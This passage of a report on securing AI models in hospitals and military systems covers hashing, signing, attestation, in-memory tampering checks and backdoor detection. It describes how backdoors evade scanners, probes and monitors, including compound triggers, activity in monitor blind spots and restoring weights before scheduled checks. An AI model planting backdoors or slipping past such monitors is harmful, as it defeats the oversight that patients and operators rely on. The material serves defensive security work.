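Finally, stricter review can reduce a victim's rights. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient harmed by such a device may have a weaker claim than someone harmed by a consumer product that no regulator reviewed.

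### One set of weights in three settings

Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it as a public chatbot. A medical software company uses the same weights in a tool that answers doctors' questions about their patients, and a defence contractor installs them on a classified network to summarise intelligence reports. The developer gives both customers its evidence about the model.

| Developer's evidence | Hospital tool | Military network |
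|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and signature | Usable until someone fine-tunes or compresses the model | The same |
| Training-data records | Usable, but the company must add records of its own data | Usable, if officials can see more than a public summary |
| Search for hidden behaviour | Repeat with patient notes and drug names | Repeat with code words, ship names and unit names |
| Accuracy tests | Repeat on realistic patients | Repeat on realistic intelligence reports |
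| Security of the computers | Produce again for the hospital's system | Produce again for the classified network |
| Decision to accept the risk | Make again | Make again |

The developer's evidence about the model file and its history transfers best to other uses, because those facts don't depend on who uses the model. Evidence about behaviour transfers poorly, since the developer's test conversations may never mention a particular warship. Military testers can't simply ask the developer to add such names, because a list of them would reveal to an attacker what the military cares about.

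Repeating the search also has a value beyond fitting the new setting. Suppose each organisation's tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding a backdoor in the shared weights. If all three run different tests and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.66.

If the hospital's supplier and the contractor rely on the developer's results, the figure stays at 0.30. Even three separate searches would change it less than the formula suggests if they all used the same method.

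If one organisation finds the backdoor, the other two benefit only if they hear about it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a weakness in a component must tell the component's maker. But the act excludes medical devices and purpose-built defence systems. So the contractor's testers might find the backdoor and classify the discovery, while the hospital keeps using the model.

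To reduce this risk, the hospital's supplier and the programme office can each write a contract that requires the developer to tell them promptly about any suspected tampering with the weights, whichever customer reports it. The programme office can also agree in advance on a warning that reveals no secrets, such as "stop using this version" with the file's fingerprint.

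## Checking that the running model is the approved one

A warning to stop using a particular version of a model helps only if a hospital or military unit can tell which version it is running. Checking this takes six steps.

| Step | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the approved version | Which files and settings officials tested | The record may omit something that affects answers |
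| 2. Compute its hash | Another copy with the same hash is identical | Someone may have replaced both the file and the hash |
| 3. Sign the hash with a protected key | The holder of the key vouched for these files | The holder may have signed a bad file or lost control of the key |
| 4. Verify on delivery and on loading | The files were unchanged at both moments | Someone may change the model after it loads |
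| 5. Restrict who can write to it | Fewer people can alter the files | An authorised person, or an intruder using their account, still can |
| 6. Check again while it runs | The model in memory matched at the last check | A change may come and go between checks |

### Recording what officials approved

The record has to include everything that can change an answer, not just the weights. A vehicle classifier, for example, produces a numbered list of scores, and a text file gives the label for each number. Someone could make the system report hostile tanks as friendly by swapping two lines in that file, without changing the weights.

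| Part | What it does | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into fragments and gives each a number | Swapping the numbers for "friendly" and "hostile" |
| Configuration | Holds the label list, standing instructions and other settings | Adding an instruction never to mention a certain ship |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights for a special task | Hiding a backdoor there while the main weights still match |
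| Quantised copy | Stores the weights less precisely so that they fit a smaller chip | Altering weights during the conversion |
| Preprocessing code | Crops and rescales images before the model receives them | Cutting off the edge of every chest X-ray |
| Decision threshold | Sets the score that raises an alarm | Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, which silences some alarms |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. It also advises them to require a component list for each AI system and to put security duties and audit rights into supplier contracts. Agencies from seven other countries, including the United States and Britain, joined in this guidance on AI supply chains, which the Centre updated in March 2026.

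Espinosa's "AI bill of materials" for medical devices now has an official counterpart. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for such lists. These include a hash of the model, the model it was derived from, the origin and hash of each data set, the preprocessing of inputs, and a signature by the list's author, but no separate entry for decision thresholds. In July, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, added component hashes and author signatures to the general list for all software. That list also covers AI software and online services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

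A complete list can still be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) uses a tool that fills in the list from a model's public page, so the list contains whatever the uploader wrote, whether or not it is accurate. A buyer should therefore ask how the supplier produced the list.

### Hashing the files

The digital fingerprint in earlier sections is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of one weight changes about half the hash's bits. There are 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash as a given one.

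A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that either is genuine. If an attacker replaces a model on a download page and puts the new file's hash beside it, a hospital that downloads both will find that they match. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the value of the check depends on how the recipient authenticates the expected hash. The hospital therefore needs to get the hash from a separate source, such as the register of approved versions.

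Hashes can protect training data in the same way. Some large image collections contain only links, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures its links lead to. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), in guidance written with allied agencies, puts the cost of buying enough domains for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curator publishes a hash of each picture, a developer can discard any that have changed.

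Speed matters because staff may skip a slow check. *Sentry* reports that an ordinary processor, which hashes the file from start to finish, took up to 26 seconds on the largest GPT-2 model. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 20 minutes. *Sentry* instead splits the model into blocks and hashes many at once on the GPU, which was up to 269 times faster.

### Signing them, and guarding the key

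A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The private key creates signatures and must stay secret. The public key can only check signatures, so anyone may have it. The approving office hashes the model and signs the hash with its private key. A recipient hashes their own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly these files.

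The recipient needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and the certificate containing the public key from the same catalogue service. Someone who controlled the whole service could replace all three. A programme office can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once through another channel and keeping it.

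If engineers sign each file separately, someone could still combine new weights with an old tokenizer, because both have valid signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that prevents this. The format, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists every file with its hash and puts a single signature over the list. If the software stores the alarm threshold an operator sets in a database, engineers have to export it to a file before the signature can cover it.

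Signatures on older versions remain valid, even when those versions have known faults. Software that loads a model should therefore also check that the version is still on the register.

#### Key custody

Anyone who gets hold of the private key can sign a tampered model, and every machine that trusts the key will accept it. Organisations often keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that creates signatures without releasing the key. An intruder who reaches the module might still use it to sign a tampered model, so two people should approve each signature.

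In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's software before the company signed it, so protecting the signing key would not have helped. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites the attack as a case of a leaked signing key, but it is better evidence of the risk of tampering before signing.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, in which Sigstore issued a short-lived certificate tied to the uploader's account and recorded each signing in a public log. If an insider signs a model without permission, the log keeps a record, but someone has to check it to find out. Armed forces may not want a public log to reveal that a model exists, but the OpenSSF signing format also works with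 private Sigstore systems and conventional keys.

Signatures on military equipment may have to stay secure for decades, and a large quantum computer could break the methods in common use. The NSA and its partners recommend quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and the same reasoning applies to signatures on the models.

#### Adoption

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue. The OpenSSF tool had reached version 1.1.1 by October 2025, according to its package listing, *model-signing 1.1.1*. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview", the company's label for features it does not yet fully support.

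NVIDIA signs a model just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between then and publication. If the developer keeps both signatures, an investigator can narrow down when a change happened.

### Quantised copies

A signature on the original weights does not cover the compressed copy that many people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed copies. Of the 198 with usable files, none included enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and expect an identical file. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data used to guide the compression appeared to be available, but details of the software and computer used for the conversion were not.

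Those details matter because some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This small difference can change how the software scales a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, but the information on the models' pages was enough for only one. Once they supplied the exact precision of each part of the model and the right rounding setting, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most servers, and five on an Arm processor. Turning off the combined operation gave the same results on different processors in most of their tests, and it had no clear effect on quality in the one model they measured.

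Without an exact match, an inspector has to decide whether tampering caused the differences. Liu and Tsai's statistical test could miss random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and it also missed an edit they had designed to evade it. A programme office would do better to do the conversion itself, using the signed original and a machine whose details are recorded, have a second team repeat the conversion, and then test and sign the result. If a supplier does the conversion, the contract should require the same records, including the calibration data file. Liu and Tsai could not recreate one such file from its published source text, and using their own version changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the compressed model.

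Successfully repeating the conversion rules out tampering during that step, but an attacker could still have prepared original weights that behave well until someone compresses them, as earlier research describes. Testers therefore have to check the compressed copy as well as the original.

### Delivery, loading and write access

CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download, to catch changes made in transit, and again just before loading, to catch changes made in storage. If the software verifies the file on disk and then reads it again to load it, an intruder could still swap the file between the two reads. *Sentry* catches such a swap by hashing the copy that has reached the GPU's memory.

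The account that runs the model needs permission to read the files but not to change them. People who can replace the model should not also control the register, the stored public key or the verification program. An intruder who can rewrite that program can make it approve any file.

### What the hardware can confirm

The verification program depends on an operating system that an intruder may also have changed. Secure boot, or verified boot, addresses this by checking each program before it runs. When the machine starts, the hardware uses a fixed public key to check the signature on the first program. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend secure boot, along with signed drivers and a separate network for managing servers.

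Secure boot usually stops at the operating system, so engineers have to extend it to cover the model. It also accepts signed software that has a security flaw. The earliest checks can fail too, as Eclypsium showed by bypassing the start-up protection on a server's networking processor.

#### Attestation

Attestation relies on a security chip that keeps a running value in a register. Before each item loads, the software hashes the item and the chip updates the register:

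new value = H(old value, H(item)),

where H is the hash function. Later software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so it cannot erase an earlier item from the record without restarting the machine. To check the machine, a verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, and the verifier compares the value with the one it expects for the approved version. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer.

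The method covers only the items that the software hashed. Many systems hash only the start-up programs, so a correct attestation from them is no evidence about the model. The attested value also describes what the machine loaded, so if someone changes a weight in memory an hour later, a new attestation will contain the same value.

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs software in a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or change. The hardware usually encrypts this memory and provides evidence of which program is running there (attestation). The NSA and its partners recommend such "secure enclaves" for processing AI data.

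Running the model in a protected area of the processor would block many intruders who control the rest of the server. It would not help if the program inside had a flaw or loaded a tampered model, and attackers who can attach equipment to the memory have defeated some versions. The protection also has to cover the GPU, because otherwise the weights leave the protected area whenever the GPU needs them.

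#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory in servers commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. This lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed or lead to a wrong repair, which is how the *GPUThor* attack got past it.

Error-correcting memory does not protect against deliberate writes. When a program or device writes a new value to memory in the normal way, the hardware calculates matching check bits. A weight changed through direct memory access, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, would therefore pass the error check.

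### After the model has loaded

Suppose a hospital server checks the signature on its sepsis model file at 8:00 and copies the weights into memory. At 10:15 an intruder changes some of the weights in memory. When an administrator repeats the check at 10:30, it succeeds because it reads only the unaltered file on disk, but the server is running the model from the copy in memory.

A check on a running model has to read the copy in memory. Engineers can hash the loaded weights when they approve the system and repeat the calculation at intervals. If they repeat it every ten minutes, a change could go unnoticed for up to ten minutes, and an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights before the next check. Irregular intervals make that harder. The check also has to include the program code, since *GPUBreach* altered a mathematics library and left the weights unchanged.

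Checking a random sample of blocks is cheaper but poor at finding small edits. If a model occupies *N* blocks and an attacker has changed *m* of them, checking *k* different blocks finds at least one change with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If ten of a model's million blocks have been changed, a sample of 1,000 blocks has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a sample of about 259,000 blocks, more than a quarter of the model. Liu and Tsai derive the same rule, that the necessary sample grows in proportion to *N*/*m*, the total number of blocks divided by the number changed.

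Staff can also run a few inputs with known answers every hour. This would quickly reveal a model that had become useless, as in *GPUHammer*, but would probably miss a backdoor. Reloading the verified file on a schedule removes even undetected changes in memory, although an intruder who still controls the machine can make them again.

All these checks are weak if they run on the machine they are checking. An intruder with full control of that machine can give the checking program the original weights while the model uses the altered ones. Running the check in a protected area or on separate hardware makes this harder, provided the intruder cannot choose which memory the check reads.

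### A battlefield device, a hospital server and a cloud service

| | Disconnected battlefield device | Hospital server | Vendor's cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The unit | The hospital, often under the vendor's control | The vendor |
| Who can hash the files | The device and depot staff | The hospital, if the vendor allows access | Only the vendor |
| Particular weakness | Enemy capture; no news of withdrawn versions | Many people and suppliers with access | The vendor can change the model unseen |
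| Most useful evidence | Attestation at the depot before each mission | Signed list that includes local settings | Attestation tied to the buyer's connection |

A device can verify a signature without a network connection if it already holds the public key. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification as a feature. An offline device does not receive notice when officials withdraw a key or model version, so depot staff should load the current register before each mission. The device should never carry the private signing key, because an enemy who captured the device could use the key to sign models for the whole fleet.

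The hospital's main difficulty is that it shares control of the system with others. The vendor may sign the model, while the hospital sets the alarm threshold and a contractor maintains the server. The vendor's signature cannot cover a threshold that the hospital chose later, so the hospital needs to sign its own settings. If the software also stores the hash of the signed list with each result, an investigator can later tell which version was used for a particular patient.

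A cloud customer sends questions and receives answers but has no model file to hash. Under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidelines, anyone who writes a list without access to the model file should mark the file's hash "unknown", and a customer writing its own list will usually have to do so. Even if the vendor supplies a hash, the customer can't confirm that it belongs to the model answering the questions. The vendor might use several compressed copies or replace the model overnight.

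Confidential computing can help a customer check which model a vendor is running. The vendor's hardware could sign a statement that a particular program had loaded a model with the approved hash. The statement would also need to include the encryption key for the customer's connection, because otherwise the vendor could present evidence from one machine and send answers from another. If the vendor doesn't offer this, the customer has to rely on a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and gives an auditor access. Relying on a contract may be acceptable for drafting letters, but for intelligence summaries or treatment advice it is a good reason to prefer a model that the customer can install on its own computers.

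### A model poisoned before signing

In one of Tanveer's experiments, changing about 0.0002 per cent of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, made it produce a chosen output when a trigger appeared. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered and original models had the same top prediction for the next word fragment at every position tested. If someone made such a change before approval, the register would contain the altered model's hash, signed by the approving office. The backdoored model would then pass secure boot, attestation and every later check in memory because it would match the approved hash.

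The NSA and its partners suggest asking providers to certify that their models are free from known compromised data. This gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but an honest provider can unknowingly certify a model with a backdoor. If that model is approved, checking that the running model matches it would protect the backdoor, because the check would reject a clean copy as an unauthorised change.

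## Testing whether the approved model was already compromised

Reviewers also have to look for hidden behaviour that was in the model before anyone signed it. Ordinary acceptance tests are poorly suited to this because they reveal the behaviour only if the test inputs happen to include its trigger.

### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction *p* of inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

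(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each test independently has probability *p* of showing the fault, the probability of missing it in all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, testers need about 3/*p* tests.

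A fault that affects one image in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests to find, which is manageable. But suppose the trigger is a sequence of three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random three-word sequence matches it on average once in 125 trillion attempts, so testers would need about 375 trillion tests, which would take 12 years at a million a second. Testing with realistic documents may not help either, because if the attacker's phrase never occurs in the kind of text the testers collect, no number of tests on that text will expose the backdoor.

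Attackers can also make accidental activation rarer by requiring several triggers to appear together. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning language models, describes such backdoors. If two triggers independently occur in one in 1,000 inputs each, both occur together in one in a million, and the number of tests needed rises from 3,000 to 3 million.

Testers have a better chance of finding crude backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it examined, almost regardless of where those words appeared in the prompt. A careful attacker can reduce this accidental triggering. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the AI editor revised its work until near-copies of the trigger raised the error rate by less than 4 percentage points.

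Overall accuracy can hide even errors that appear in testing. Liu and colleagues point out that an edit may make a model worse on positive reviews and slightly better on negative ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Testers of a vehicle classifier should therefore count hostile vehicles labelled friendly separately from friendly vehicles labelled hostile.

### Reconstructing the trigger

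Testers can actively search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes some clean images and one possible answer, then looks for the smallest change that, when applied to every image, makes the model give that answer. It repeats this for each possible answer. Making the model label pictures of tanks, lorries and cars "friendly" should normally take a large change. If a small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor whose trigger the patch approximates. The search usually needs a few clean examples and the model's weights, which are used to work out what change to try next.

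IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, tested this approach on a large scale. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Reese and colleagues report AUCs from 0.61 to 1.00 for trigger reconstruction across 17 test rounds.

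The results closest to battlefield identification come from object detection, in which a model must both find and name the objects in a scene. A method called ODSCAN classified 594 such models as compromised or clean with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. Six methods adapted from tests for simpler image classifiers averaged 61 per cent.

Language models have too many possible triggers to search directly, so the BAIT method searches for the attacker's chosen output instead. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence teaches it to follow each word with the next, and some of that tendency remains when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of the sentence and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. It achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, including three OpenAI models that the researchers could query but not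 inspect, and scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's main language-model round.

BAIT looks for a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker. A backdoor that changes "possibly" to "confirmed" in whatever report the model summarises has no such sentence. Methods for images have a similar weakness because they assume a small, consistent trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, they work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like normal data, such as a red car.

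Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned training text, finds recurring fragments and ranks them as possible triggers by their effects on the model. On models backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six cases.

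Other researchers have tested the idea behind the scanner on different backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A person reading the top few results might therefore have noticed the topic, but the output would not have activated the backdoor.

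Tanveer ran a similar memory test on two altered copies of a small Llama model. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned data, and it produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never produced the trigger. Tanveer had edited the other copy's weights directly, and it produced neither the phrase nor the trigger, as expected, because a direct edit involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

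### Examining internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for each input, unlike its weights, which stay the same across inputs. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that often just takes a weighted sum of activations, to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The probe requires access to the model's activations, which cloud customers rarely have.

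Probes work very well when the researchers know the trigger. In TrojAI's tests on language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model on examples where the target response came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response came at a random later point.

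Finding internal features that reveal a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not always control the switch. Researchers could suppress the switch by removing other features later in the model.

The main difficulty for an acceptance test is that a dormant backdoor may leave the activations looking normal, so reviewers still need an input that contains the trigger or comes close to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected a hidden switch in behaviour with an AUC above 0.99 after training on generic examples without the trigger. Such a probe can be built without knowledge of the trigger, but it must be running when the trigger arrives,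 so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it beforehand.

An attacker who knows which probe the reviewers use could also train the backdoor to evade it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A monitor that looks for signs of harmful requests might therefore miss a request containing the trigger.

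### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A reviewer who has a clean original can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row more than three standard deviations above the average change. In the Phi-2 model whose backdoor had almost no effect on ordinary prompts, the largest score was 226, far above the threshold of three.

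The comparison is much less useful if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model. Tanveer made three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one of them harmless:

| Change to the model | Largest score | Flagged? |
|---|---:|---|
| Direct edit that planted a backdoor | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | Yes |

The comparison could raise an alarm every time a hospital fine-tunes its models. If nobody should have changed the weights, a hash is enough to detect a change, but the comparison also shows investigators where to look.

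Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean original. It feeds the model rare word fragments, looks for unusual activations and checks whether the output contains suspicious actions, such as a request to run a program. Its verdicts on 22 model files were:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

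The four correct identifications came with evidence an investigator could use, such as a fragment that made the model output a request to open the calculator. But an approving official who required a "clean" verdict would have rejected every file. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules using some of these files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

### Training a detector on known bad models

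Another approach is to train hundreds of models, plant backdoors in about half of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. The finished detector is fast and needs no test inputs. One TrojAI team selected the 1,000 most informative weights and combined them in a weighted sum. The table compares the standard version of that team's detector with the best trigger-reconstruction result from the same round.

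| TrojAI round | Weight classifier (AUC) | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The weight classifier did extremely well in the 2022 object-detection round but little better than guessing in the 2023 round, although both rounds set the same kind of task. The 2022 round used two model designs and one data set, while the 2023 round used three designs and several data sets. A high score on one family of models is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will work on another.

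Detection is difficult partly because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves every answer unchanged but moves the weights to different places in the file. When the team sorted the weights before classifying them, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit readers trained from random starting weights. For a type of image classifier that developers had fine-tuned from a common starting model, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80 because sorting discarded informative positions.

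Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting a lower success rate. The TrojAI testers took four detectors that had scored perfectly on language models and tried them on backdoors that worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) rebuilt a published detector for adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.65 when the attacker tried to hide the backdoor.

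These detectors suit a programme office that commissions a small vehicle classifier better than a hospital that buys one large language model. The office could pay the contractor to train a few hundred clean and backdoored versions with the same code and data, but the hospital could not. Either buyer would gain from using several different methods, because combinations of detectors from different TrojAI teams outperformed combinations from a single team, although the improvement was less consistent on held-out models.

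Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores in one round. That judgement seems right, because the programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights and the backdoors in that round used fixed phrases as triggers. A trigger based on an abstract topic or a turn in a long conversation would be much harder to reconstruct.

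### Testing whole battlefield systems

A detector that examines a model file cannot show whether an enemy could exploit a backdoor once the model is running in a moving vehicle with several sensors. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or under well-controlled conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the agency's SABER programme, said that nobody has a well-developed way to assess such systems once they are deployed.

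DARPA's SABER program is meant to create a red team that can test whether a model has been compromised, whether by poisoned data or by other attacks, such as physical patches that fool a camera. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), testers will receive different amounts of information about a system, to show how much their access matters. They will also have to consider several sensors at once, including cameras and laser ranging on a ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on a drone. Testing multiple sensors matters for backdoors because a painted trigger that fools an ordinary camera may be invisible to a thermal one.

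According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so its part should continue into 2028. An official who has to decide sooner can copy the approach by giving one red team the weights and training records and another only the finished system. If only the first team finds a backdoor, the official knows how much the evidence depends on access to the weights and records.

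### What theory rules out

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is one that finishes in a practical amount of time, and a backdoor is undetectable if every such test does at most negligibly better than guessing. The paper's two main results make different assumptions about what the tester can see.

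An attacker can add a hidden check to any classifier, and testers who can only send inputs and read the answers, like the customers of a cloud service, cannot detect it. If part of the input contains a valid digital signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and so cannot find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof of this assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the check.

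The other result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but only for particular learning methods. In the main method, random Fourier features, the trainer draws random numbers at the start and then learns from the data in the usual way. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem related to lattices, the grid-like structures behind much quantum-resistant cryptography. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve it. The paper also gives a version for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

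This leaves more room for defence than the word "undetectable" suggests. The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, not that attackers usually plant them, and TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary ones. The result for testers with full access does not cover every deep network trained by standard methods. It also depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers, so a buyer who supplies those numbers and verifies the training can block that construction. The theorem also does not rule out neutralising a backdoor without finding it. Reese and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that this may be a practical way around the limits of detection.

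A clean scan can't prove that a model is free of backdoors, however good the scanner, so the approving official also needs evidence about how the developer built the model.

### Certifying a narrower property

Dahlem and Vieira propose that the publisher of an adapter should rule out one hiding place for tampering in advance and prove that it has done so. Suppose a hospital runs a public language model with a monitor that reads some of the model's activations. The monitor has a blind spot, because some changes to the model's internal state don't affect the monitor's reading. In GPT-2, if the monitor reads one attention head, a part that determines which words influence each other, the blind spot covers 640 of the 768 dimensions of the internal state.

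Searching an adapter for activity in this blind spot does not help. Dahlem and Vieira found that an honestly trained adapter had 88 per cent of its strength there, and a random one had 91 per cent. Their system, ServeGuard, instead restricts what the adapter can read. If the internal state is a list of numbers *x*, the monitor reads *Mx* and an ordinary adapter adds *BAx*, where *M*, *A* and *B* are tables of numbers. The publisher has to build the adapter so that

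*A* = *CM*

for some table *C*. The adapter then adds *BC*(*Mx*), which depends only on what the monitor reads. If a hidden signal *d* is invisible to the monitor, *Md* is zero, so *BAd* is zero too and the adapter can't respond to it.

The publisher uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the buyer that the equation holds without revealing *A* or *C*. Producing a proof for one layer of GPT-2 took between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and checking it took less than 0.4 seconds. In an experiment on a model with half a billion weights, restricted adapters kept 98 to 99 per cent of the benefit of unrestricted ones.

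An adapter with a valid proof can still contain a backdoor that responds to signals the monitor reads, and the monitor has to recognise those signals as dangerous. The proof covers only the "value path", one of several routes by which a model passes information between words. The base model must be public, and any backdoor already in it remains. Within those limits, the buyer gets a guarantee that holds for every input, which testing cannot provide.

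### What an alarm means

Most detectors give a score rather than a proof, so someone has to decide what an alarm implies. Suppose one model in 10,000 is compromised, and a detector flags 90 per cent of compromised models and 5 per cent of clean ones. Among a million models, it would flag 90 of the 100 compromised ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is compromised is

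90 / (90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.18 per cent. An official who rejected every flagged model would discard about 555 clean models for each compromised one.

Relying on the figure of 1 in 10,000 is dangerous for a target classifier, though it may be sensible for a repository screening thousands of uploads. The figure is an average over many models, most of which no attacker cares about. Adversaries choose their targets deliberately, and a hostile state might put years of effort into compromising one particular model. Counts of known cases would not give a reliable figure either, because they miss the most successful backdoors.

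| Chance of compromise before the test | After an alarm | After a pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

With the same detector and the same alarm, the chance that the model is compromised ranges from negligible to two in three, depending on how likely compromise was before the test. The official has to estimate that earlier likelihood from who wanted to alter the model, who had access to it and how much of its history is documented. This estimate will be rough, so it is better to try several values than to rely on one.

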